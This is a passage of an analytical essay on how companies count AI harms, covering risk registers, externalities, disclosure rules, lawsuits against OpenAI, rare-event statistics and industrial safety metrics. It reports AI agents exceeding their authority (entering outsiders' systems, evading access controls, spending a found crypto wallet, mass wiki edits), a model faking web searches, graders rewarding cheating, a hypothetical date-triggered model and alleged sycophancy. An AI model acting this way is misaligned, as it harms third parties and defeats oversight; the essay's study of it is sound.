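Defenders of the business case can point to growing budgets. *Can AI governance catch up to innovation?*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, cites figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The number of specialised AI governance roles grew by 17% in a year, and the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. More organisations than the year before also said their policies had improved business results. These figures can't show whether companies' AI systems do less harm, and the Stanford report notes that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

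A business case can also count more than next quarter's revenue. Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues (2023), in *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics*, include direct returns, reputation and "real options", which are investments that let a company do something later without committing it to do so. Suppose a $1 million testing team would let the company start selling to hospitals earlier if a proposed law passes, and that the earlier start would be worth $10 million. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, the team is worth

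0.3 × $10 million = $3 million.

The law is a sound reason to hire the team, but it would be just as sound if the team never prevented an injury, so the company could cut the team once the law failed.

Long-term profit accounts for some harms that short-term profit misses. A company that plans ten years ahead will take more care to keep customers' trust and to avoid medical errors that may lead to lawsuits. But a longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually costs the company money. In the fraud example, with a 1% chance of scandal, 20 years of the delay would cost the company $60 million and save it $20 million, so its managers would reject the delay however far ahead they planned.

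The hardest objection to answer is that interviews cannot show what would have happened without the KPI requirement. Managers who were free to ignore KPIs might have spent the money on pet projects, or on whichever harm was in the news. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing similar teams in one company, only some of which had to link a harm to a KPI before they could get money.

The existing comparisons between companies don't isolate the effect of requiring a business case. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to support responsible AI, but start-ups also have less money for everything. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) asked organisations to choose the risks they considered relevant and then report how far they had dealt with them, so it did not cover what companies had done about harms they overlooked.

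Research on other social causes has had mixed results. Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* reports that David Mayer and colleagues asked 141 working adults about times they had raised a social issue with management, and also surveyed 88 pairs of employees and managers. In both surveys, employees won more support when they made a moral case and tied it to the organisation's mission. In the survey of pairs, an economic case alone did less well. This counts against a strict reading of premise 1 and fits COSO's suggestion that boards check strategy against the company's core values. But when the researchers asked 170 adults to imagine being supervisors considering a green technology, the economic argument persuaded them more than the moral one. Mayer suggested they may have acted on a belief that managers should always think of the bottom line.

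University of Waterloo's *A Dollar for a Tree or a Tree for a Dollar?* describes a more direct test of whether expressing a good cause in dollars changes how much people spend on it. Participants played managers who could spend up to $1,000 in experimental currency on planting trees at $1 each, and any money left over slightly increased their own pay. The researchers asked some of them how many dollars they would spend and others how many trees they would plant. Those who already supported such spending paid for an average of 545 trees when asked in dollars and 713, or 31% more, when asked in trees. The main experiment had only 34 participants, all students, but 38 experienced managers responded similarly.

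Both groups answered with a number, so the experiment isn't evidence against using numbers. It suggests that a sympathetic manager may approve more if staff ask for money to prevent 10,000 frauds than if they ask for $3 million. The wording had no effect on participants who opposed such spending.

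## Harms to people outside the company's accounts

When criminals use the company's assistant to defraud strangers (Harm B), the company collects a subscription fee and each victim loses $1,000. Economists call a loss like this an externality: a cost that falls on people who took no part in a transaction and that the price doesn't reflect. How much of it appears in the company's own figures depends on the share the company ends up paying:

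company's expected loss = probability × harm × share the company pays.

Some fraud is practically certain every year, so the probability here is 1. The harm is $20 million. If the company pays 1% of it, its expected loss is

1 × $20 million × 0.01 = $0.2 million a year.

The company bears the whole $10 million cost of its outages (Harm A). Fraud therefore does twice as much damage as outages but costs the company one-fiftieth as much.

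A share as low as 1% is plausible. Suppose one victim in ten learns that an AI wrote the message, half of those find out whose AI it was, and one in five of those gets the money back from the company. Then 200 of the 20,000 victims recover $200,000 in total. The other 19,800 also lost $1,000 each but recover nothing from the company.

The share of the harm that the company pays also determines which safeguards are worth buying. The delay on bulk messages in the earlier example would cost the company $3 million a year in lost customers and save strangers $10 million. If the company paid 1% of the harm, the delay would save it $100,000. It would have to pay 30% before the delay covered its cost.

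### When fraud becomes "reputational risk"

Staff who can't get a budget with $0.2 million may look for a larger cost to the company, and bad publicity is the obvious candidate. Using the earlier guess of a 1% chance of a $200 million scandal, they could write this line in the risk register:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Expected loss | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational damage from misuse of the assistant | 1% a year | $200 million | $2 million a year | Head of communications |

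This is ten times the cost of the claims, so it makes a better budget request, but it also changes what counts as a solution. Suppose a crisis communications plan costs $300,000 a year and would halve the damage from a scandal. It would save the company $1 million a year without preventing any fraud. The delay would prevent 10,000 frauds, but it would save the company only $1.1 million in claims and scandal damage combined, less than its $3 million cost.

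Some safeguards would even make this line look worse. For example, a hidden marker in the assistant's text could help banks recognise scams and warn their customers, but it would also help journalists trace the scams to the company, which raises the chance of a scandal.

In the example above, 18,000 of the 20,000 victims never learn that an AI was involved. They can't complain about the company or tell a reporter about it, so they add almost nothing to its reputational risk. If the assistant's writing improved until nobody could tell it was AI-generated, the company's expected reputational loss might fall while the thefts continued.

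The line is still better than none, because it gives one manager a reason to look at fraud. The company could also add a column for losses to other people and enter $20 million there. If it conforms to ISO 42001, its impact assessment is a good place to look for that figure.

### To whom a risk must matter

Companies also describe their risks in public reports that follow legal rules. Those rules are based on materiality, the test of how much a fact must matter, and to whom, to be reported.

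Under financial materiality, a fact must matter to investors. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. It later applied the same standard to decisions about buying and selling shares. For uncertain events, courts weigh an event's probability against its size in light of the company's whole activity. Harm B costs the company $0.2 million, or 0.01% of its $2 billion in net assets. On that figure alone, an investor would have little reason to care.

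Under double materiality, a fact belongs in a company's report if it matters to investors or if it concerns a significant effect of the company on people or the environment. The European Union (EU) adopted this test in its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022. Under the detailed standards issued in 2023, a company judges the severity of a harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right. If the harm has not yet happened, the company also considers its likelihood, but for possible human rights abuses severity takes precedence. How much of the harm's cost falls on the company does not affect whether the harm is material on this second ground.

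Even so, fraud against strangers fits awkwardly into the 2023 standards, which have separate chapters for a company's own workers, workers in its supply chain, affected communities, and consumers and end-users. The victims of Harm B don't use the assistant, and they are scattered across many countries instead of forming a community. A company that judged the fraud to be material would have to write its own disclosure, which the standards allow.

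Far fewer companies now have to report. The original directive covered most companies with more than 250 employees. In early 2026 the EU restricted it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, but kept double materiality. Many of the companies still covered will first report in 2028, on the 2027 financial year. A European AI developer with 900 employees and billions in revenue would be exempt, however many people its products affected. A foreign group can still be covered if it has more than €450 million of turnover in the EU and a large enough subsidiary or branch there.

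Reporting a harm doesn't make the company pay for it. At most, reporting indirectly raises the share the company pays, by giving victims, journalists and regulators figures they could not have collected themselves.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. A company that does this in the United States must list its "risk factors", meaning whatever could hurt people who buy the shares. Anthropic's list runs to about 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

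Many of the listed dangers are to other people, but Anthropic describes them as costs to itself. The passages in this table come from Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

| What could go wrong | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Its models improve faster than its safety measures. | More "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" |
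| Another developer's AI causes a serious incident. | Damage to the industry's reputation, a public backlash and new regulation |
| Data centres use scarce land, water and power. | New requirements or charges from regulators |

The second row covers a disaster in which Anthropic had no part, yet it too is listed because of how it might affect Anthropic's business.

The filing also covers harms to people outside the company. Anthropic lists phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money, among the ways people could misuse its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage where Anthropic acknowledges that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "harm society". Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of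 them reached an individual's personal information.

Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both judgements can be right, because Mills compared the filing with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz looked in it for what Anthropic believes about AI. The length of a warning is poor evidence of how frank it is. Printed warnings also protect a company, since investors who lose money will find it harder to claim that it hid the risk.

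Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. He wants the company to also file a "Public Risk Statement". His examples of what it could contain come from a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam, and include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label traumatic material. Neither case involved Anthropic's products, so they are weak evidence that its filing was incomplete, but they illustrate the kind of victim that a document written for investors need not mention.

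Being candid about AI's harms can be a financial risk for a company. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". If a company publishes an estimate of fraud victims' losses, the victims' lawyers could use it against the company.

Anthropic also has a legal duty that most companies lack. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". On paper, a manager can therefore argue for protecting people outside the company without first finding a cost to the company.

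How much the duty changes in practice is uncertain. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come if the public benefit "becomes costly". Delaware law, which governs the company, lets only sufficiently large shareholders, and not fraud victims, sue over the balance its directors strike.

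### How liability raises the share

Legal liability is the most direct way to turn other people's losses into the company's. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence that uses the same arithmetic as a risk register. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the injury times the size of the loss. The test counts the victim's full loss, regardless of how much the defendant would otherwise have paid. By this test, the company should add the delay on bulk messages, because the delay would cost it $3 million and save strangers $10 million.

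If every victim sued and won, the share would be 100% and the company's finance team would reach the same answer as the judge. Three things usually keep the share much lower.

Delay makes future costs count for less. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year treats a $1 million payment due in five years as a cost of about $620,000 today. A manager with quarterly goals discounts it even more, since someone else may be running the product when the payment is due.

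A fraud victim also has to prove that the assistant contributed to the loss, but the records of who asked it for what are on the company's computers. The company can reply that the criminal made the decision and could have written the fraudulent message without help. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has made a similar argument about a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. According to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026), OpenAI says that ChatGPT isn't responsible and merely provided factual information.

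Third, the company can settle. Suppose it pays 200 fraud victims in full on condition that they drop their case. Those victims recover their losses, but no court has decided whether the company was negligent. The next victim must therefore start a new case from the beginning, and the company can treat the $200,000 it paid as a running cost. Liability also has a ceiling, since a company can't pay out more than it has.

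Outsiders do sometimes win large sums. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a claim by authors over pirated copies of their work. The authors did not have to be Anthropic's customers. They had a list of about 500,000 works, and American copyright law allows damages for each work without proof of lost sales. The victims of Harm B have no such list and no fixed sum per fraud, so they would have to prove almost everything case by case.

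### The states' suits against OpenAI

A state can sue when individual victims lack the money or the evidence. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Eight more sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately in their own courts, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that they share the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical.

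The eight states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and told the public it was safe while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages. States generally calculate penalties by the number of violations, so a company can owe a large amount even if nobody has added up the victims' losses.

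OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. It also said, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures describe the typical teenager, not the exceptions that the states' case concerns. If 99 teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spent five hours, the average would still be about 13 minutes.

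Many of the people the states describe as victims were ChatGPT users, so the suits are weaker evidence about harm to third parties (people who are not the company's customers, users or owners). A user can say that OpenAI's assurances about safety misled them, but someone who received a scam message probably never read those assurances, so a claim about deceiving consumers fits their case poorly.

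Some of the allegations concern outsiders. The eight states allege that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida's complaint discusses both the suicide of a 16-year-old user and the university shooting, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The complaint includes claims for negligence and for strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if it wasn't careless. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state also wants the court to declare OpenAI's marketing and sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights of the general public. If courts accept these claims, harms to outsiders will be much more likely to be counted in the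 company's accounts.

Settlements could be large enough to change a company's calculations. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Most of those children were users themselves. Levy writes that Meta then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures. It had an obvious reason to do so once it had to pay for its own.

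### Whether companies should count these harms at all

Some people would say the company is right to ignore Harm B until the law requires it to act. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers who spend shareholders' money on social causes are in effect levying a tax, though nobody elected them. On this view, a regulator should decide how much fraud prevention is worth and make every company pay for it. The cost would then appear in the company's accounts, and the company could keep using its ordinary metrics.

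Competition makes this argument stronger. If only one company delays bulk messages, some criminals will move to a rival's assistant. If 80% of the prevented fraud happens there instead, the delay saves strangers $2 million a year, less than the $3 million it costs. The same delay at every company might save them nearly all of the $10 million. In its reply to the states, OpenAI made a related point by asking for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry" and not just to one company.

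But regulators can't put a price on a harm until they know it exists, and often only the company can find out, because it has the conversations, the account records and the results of its scam tests. If the company waits for a regulator to ask about fraud while the regulator waits for evidence of it, neither may count the harm for years. Regulators can also drop a harm from their own calculations, as the EPA did with the health benefits of cleaner air.

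Counting the harm can be separated from deciding what it is worth. Suppose a regulator charged every AI company $500 for each fraud its assistant helped to commit. The delay would prevent 10,000 frauds a year, saving this company $5 million annually, and its managers would approve it on business grounds without having to decide what a stranger's loss is worth. The company would still have to count the frauds, and since it would pay for each one it found, someone else would have to check the count.

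## Rare harms and the meaning of a quiet year

Fraud against strangers (Harm B) has 20,000 victims a year, so a regulator has cases to count. Dangerous medical advice (Harm C) occurs in only one conversation in 10 million, so a company can test its assistant at length, find nothing, and truthfully enter a zero in its risk register. That zero is stronger evidence of safety the more chances the harm had to appear.

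### The rule of three

Suppose the company tests 100,000 conversations. At Harm C's true rate, the chance of seeing even one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1%.

The test will almost certainly come back clean whether or not the company has fixed the problem.

A clean test does rule out high rates. If each conversation has a probability p of containing dangerous advice, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a clean result would have been only 5% likely:

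(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n trials with no event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/n. The table applies this rule to an assistant that handles 1 billion conversations a year.

| Clean test conversations | Upper bound on the rate | Cases a year at that rate | Chance that a test this size would reveal Harm C |
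|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 95% |

The company could write "up to 30,000 cases a year" in its register instead of "none found". Both entries describe the same test of 100,000 conversations, but the first is more likely to lead a manager to ask for a larger test. The assistant handles 30 million conversations in about 11 days, so users will probably encounter the problem long before the testers do.

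The same arithmetic limits what developers can detect. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 public conversations. They note that in a sample that size, a behaviour needs a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. OpenAI also does this with its own users' past conversations before releasing a model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company can't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Harm C is about 50 times rarer than that.

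The bound also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that graders recognise dangerous advice. If graders miss half the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n.

A company has far fewer years of data than conversations. Even after ten years without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the annual probability of one is 26%. A quiet year is some evidence of safety, but not much. Suppose managers think the annual chance of a serious incident is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. A quiet year is 99% likely in the first case and 90% likely in the second, so after seeing one, they should raise their probability that the chance is 1% from 50% to about 52%.

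A year can also look quiet because harms go unreported. Harm C injures about 100 users a year. If only one victim in 200 realises that the assistant was to blame and tells the company, the company will hear of no cases in 61% of years.

### A low rate and a low count

Even when a company can measure a rare problem, it has to choose whether to report a rate or a count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* used that total to convert the two rates for mental-health crises into numbers of people. The third count below is calculated from the same total.

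| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People a week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rate and the count are both correct, but the rate is better for comparing two versions of a model and the count is better for deciding how many crisis specialists to hire. The rate also depends on whether the company divides by users or by messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users but 0.01% of messages, so a manager could make the problem look seven times smaller by reporting the share of messages.

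The rate of unsatisfactory responses can fall while their number rises. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced the rate of unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If the number of such conversations then tripled, the number of unsatisfactory responses would rise by 5% (0.35 × 3 = 1.05).

These counts don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users would have been in distress anyway, and some show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI also warns that detecting rare conditions produces false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.02% of users are in crisis, and the detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 558,000 people, or 0.07% of users, and most of them would not be in crisis. A detector that missed many people in crisis would produce too low a count.

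### What BP and Transocean counted

Heavy industry has long dealt with rare but severe harms. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP set up and paid for an independent review of its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) became known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker.

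The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failed equipment, which can cause an explosion. Before the accident, BP had mainly used injury rates to measure both, and it took their improvement as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. The panel concluded that the data had given BP "a false sense of confidence".

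Better handrails prevent falls but do nothing about corroded pipes. Falls are far more common than explosions, so they dominate the injury rate, and a company can improve that rate for years while its pipes get worse. The panel warned that time without a process accident can itself make people complacent, and that they "can forget to be afraid."

BP had some better information. It tracked several measures relevant to process safety but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. Its auditors kept finding the same problems, including overdue inspections and equipment tests. Staff combined the figures as reports moved up the company, so the division in charge of refining did not receive separate formal results for each refinery.

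Five years later, on 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, nine of them employees of Transocean, the rig's owner. The following April, Transocean told investors that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history". According to ENR's *Executives of Firm in Gulf Oil Spill Get 'Safety' Bonuses*, the company acknowledged the deaths but pointed to an "exemplary statistical safety record", measured by its total recordable incident rate.

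That rate is usually the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. An invented example shows how it can improve in a year with a disaster. A company's staff work 40 million hours and have 200 recordable injuries, for a rate of 1.0. The next year an explosion kills 11 people, but there are only 139 other injuries:

150 × 200,000 / 40,000,000 = 0.75.

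The rate has fallen by a quarter, because a death adds as much to it as a cut that needs stitches. Adding a measure of severity may not fix this. Gilbert and Tracy (2011), in *"2010 Safest Year In Company History" Says Transocean*, reported that Transocean had considered the severity of incidents as well as their rate.

Both cases show that a company can have a low injury rate and still have a catastrophe. They don't prove that relying on injury rates caused either explosion, and the Baker Panel was told to leave the causes of the accident to other investigators. Two disasters also can't show how well injury rates predict disasters in general, because panels rarely study companies with low injury rates and no explosions.

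### Leading and lagging indicators

An injury rate is a lagging indicator, meaning it records harm after it happens. A leading indicator measures conditions that make future harm more or less likely, such as the share of safety valves overdue for inspection. The Baker Panel recommended that BP use both kinds together and help the industry agree on a common set. For Harm C, a lagging indicator would be the number of confirmed injuries from medical advice. Leading indicators could include the share of deliberately difficult medical questions that the assistant answers dangerously, and the time staff take to review a conversation the filters have flagged.

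Leading indicators are useful mainly because they produce enough data to reveal a change. A refinery may go decades without an explosion, but if it has 10,000 inspections due each year, managers can see within a quarter that the overdue share has risen from 1% to 3%. Key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs) can both serve as leading indicators.

A leading indicator helps only if it is connected to the harm and somebody acts on it. BP's overdue inspections were visible before the Texas City explosion. For AI, the connection is often a guess, because researchers have rarely traced a test score to an injury. If the assistant's dangerous answers come mostly from long conversations about several medicines, scores on a test of short questions could improve every quarter while the number of victims stayed at 100.

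### Counting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Suppose that for every user injured by the assistant's advice, a filter stops 20 equally dangerous answers. The company then has 2,000 near misses a year to learn from as well as 100 injuries, and it can find the near misses without waiting for victims to come forward.

OpenAI has disclosed incidents of this general kind involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI set up a public page for such cases. By mid-October it had listed 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One agent got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet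 it had found, which its testers had not given it. In some of these incidents the agents did enter other people's systems, so they were more than near misses, but they did far less damage than similar behaviour might do elsewhere.

The reports helped OpenAI stop models from using the live internet during training and testing, and extend its monitoring to cover all of that activity. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed. The company then used those failures to build new tests.

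But staff can only report what they notice. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. It learned about the 26 June wallet payment in September. A safety dashboard for that quarter would have shown far fewer incidents than occurred. In the hospital case, an AI system that graded the agent's work marked some of the offending responses as correct. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, warns that undetected cheating is rewarded during training, which makes further cheating more likely. Failing to detect a near miss can therefore raise the risk as well as distort the count.

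The Baker Panel thought BP's system probably led to under-reporting of near misses too, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP's senior executives to improve incident reporting. Better reporting makes the numbers look worse at first. If an AI company investigates twice as many suspicious events and its recorded near misses rise from 50 to 90, its models may have become safer, but anyone who judges the team by the total will think safety has declined.

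Companies can also leave out cases they know about. OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, which OpenAI did not initially disclose. It later explained that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Leaving out similar incidents might be reasonable when choosing examples to teach engineers, but it makes the list of shared incidents useless for estimating a rate, which depends on how often similar incidents happen.

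The law does not yet fill this gap. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover these events. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' edits does not fit neatly into either category. Outsiders can compile their own lists, as the AI evaluator METR did in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents performed and how many incidents went unrecorded.

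### Forecasting from smaller samples

A company that can't run 30 million tests may be able to extrapolate from fewer. A model can answer a query safely nearly every time and still have a small chance of answering it harmfully, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each test query. Researchers can often calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer, without generating millions of answers.

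They then look at the most dangerous queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 gets a harmful answer once in 10^8 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10^4. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will get a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 once in 10. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries, with one answer to each, would probably have found no harmful answers.

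Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is impressive for such a small sample, but for Harm C a factor of ten would cover anything from 10 to 1,000 victims a year. Across their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

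*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* takes a different approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes making an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers often, and then correcting for the difference. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the original model is a million times less likely to give it. The estimated rate for the original is

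0.1 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 10 million.

That takes 1,000 attempts instead of 30 million. But the unsafe version may misbehave differently from the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method that blends a model with an unsafe one, and a comment on it gives an example of this problem. If the unsafe model always says "numbskull" but the original would sometimes say "buffoon", the blend can miss the second insult and make the estimate too low.

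All these methods require the company to know what it is looking for, and they work best when future use resembles the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Harmless conversations in 2026, however many, would not put a useful bound on what the model does in 2032.

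Forecasting errors can be large even for behaviours that aren't especially rare. OpenAI's forecasts from past conversations were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report one that was 21 times too low. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, a model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The true figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix. OpenAI discovered the error by checking its forecast after release. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations, that check would require tens of millions of conversations and a reliable way to grade them.

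### Paying for safety numbers

A company can also give managers a personal reason to care about safety by tying their pay to it. At Transocean, safety accounted for a quarter of executives' cash bonuses, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). The chief executive, Steve Newman, received a total bonus of $374,062 for 2010. Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reports that, after widespread press coverage, senior executives said they would donate their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

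The obvious repair is to cancel the bonus after a disaster, but rare events make this a weak incentive. Suppose an executive can earn a $100,000 safety bonus, and cutting maintenance would raise the annual chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The cut reduces the executive's expected bonus by only

0.9% × $100,000 = $900.

If the savings add $5,000 to the part of the bonus that depends on profit, the executive gains $4,100 by making a disaster ten times as likely. Most executives have other reasons to avoid disasters, including their careers and consciences, but the safety bonus adds little to those reasons.

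Tying pay to more frequent events, such as near misses, gives a stronger incentive, but it also gives people a reason not to report them. Suppose a team has 40 near misses a year and reports 30, and managers offer a bonus if reports fall below 20. The team could spend months improving the assistant, or it could report only 19 near misses and change nothing else. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it is especially harmful here because the missing reports might have revealed the next accident.

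A company could instead reward reports that lead to a repair, and have people outside the team search a sample of conversations for cases the team missed. Staff might then pad the total with trivial reports. Reviewers would need time to discard those, but they can't investigate a near miss that the team kept quiet about.

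## Diffuse harms that no single user notices

Harm D, the slightly worse decisions that the assistant leads its users to make, is diffuse, meaning it is small for each person and large in total. A team can keep quiet about a near miss only if somebody noticed it, but with Harm D there may be nothing to notice.

A company that reviews enough conversations will eventually find a case of Harm C, which is rare but serious for each victim. To find Harm D, the company has to compare large groups of users, because each piece of advice looks reasonable when reviewed on its own.

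Harm D costs each of 10 million users $2 a year, or $20 million in total. Users don't complain or cancel their subscriptions over a loss they haven't noticed, so churn stays the same. Few lawyers would take on a $2 claim, and even a joint lawsuit would have to show that the assistant caused the losses.

### Whether tiny harms add up

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each used to inflict severe pain on one victim. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up the current by one notch on all thousand victims. Once every torturer has pressed the button, the victims are in the same severe pain as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

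Each torturer could plead that pressing the button made no difference. This is awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and, as Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?*, can condemn an act only if it changes something. Jeff McMahan quotes Parfit's reply in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021): even if no torturer causes any pain alone, they "together impose great suffering on a thousand victims". Others reply that some of the presses must make the pain worse, or it would never become severe. Nefsky (2016) disagrees in *Featured Philosop-her*, arguing that in some cases of collective harm a single act has no chance of making a difference.

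A company can't use the torturers' excuse, because its single decision to release an update affects all 10 million users and makes a $20 million difference. The company is more like Parfit's Single Torturer, who presses one button that gives each of a thousand people an imperceptible shock.

There is good reason to give Harm D less weight than the $1,000 thefts in Harm B, although both total $20 million. Losing $1,000 may leave someone unable to pay the rent, which losing $2 hardly ever does. But Harm D shouldn't be ignored, because even at a tenth of its dollar value it would come to $2 million a year, above the $1 million level at which the company in the earlier risk register example had to respond.

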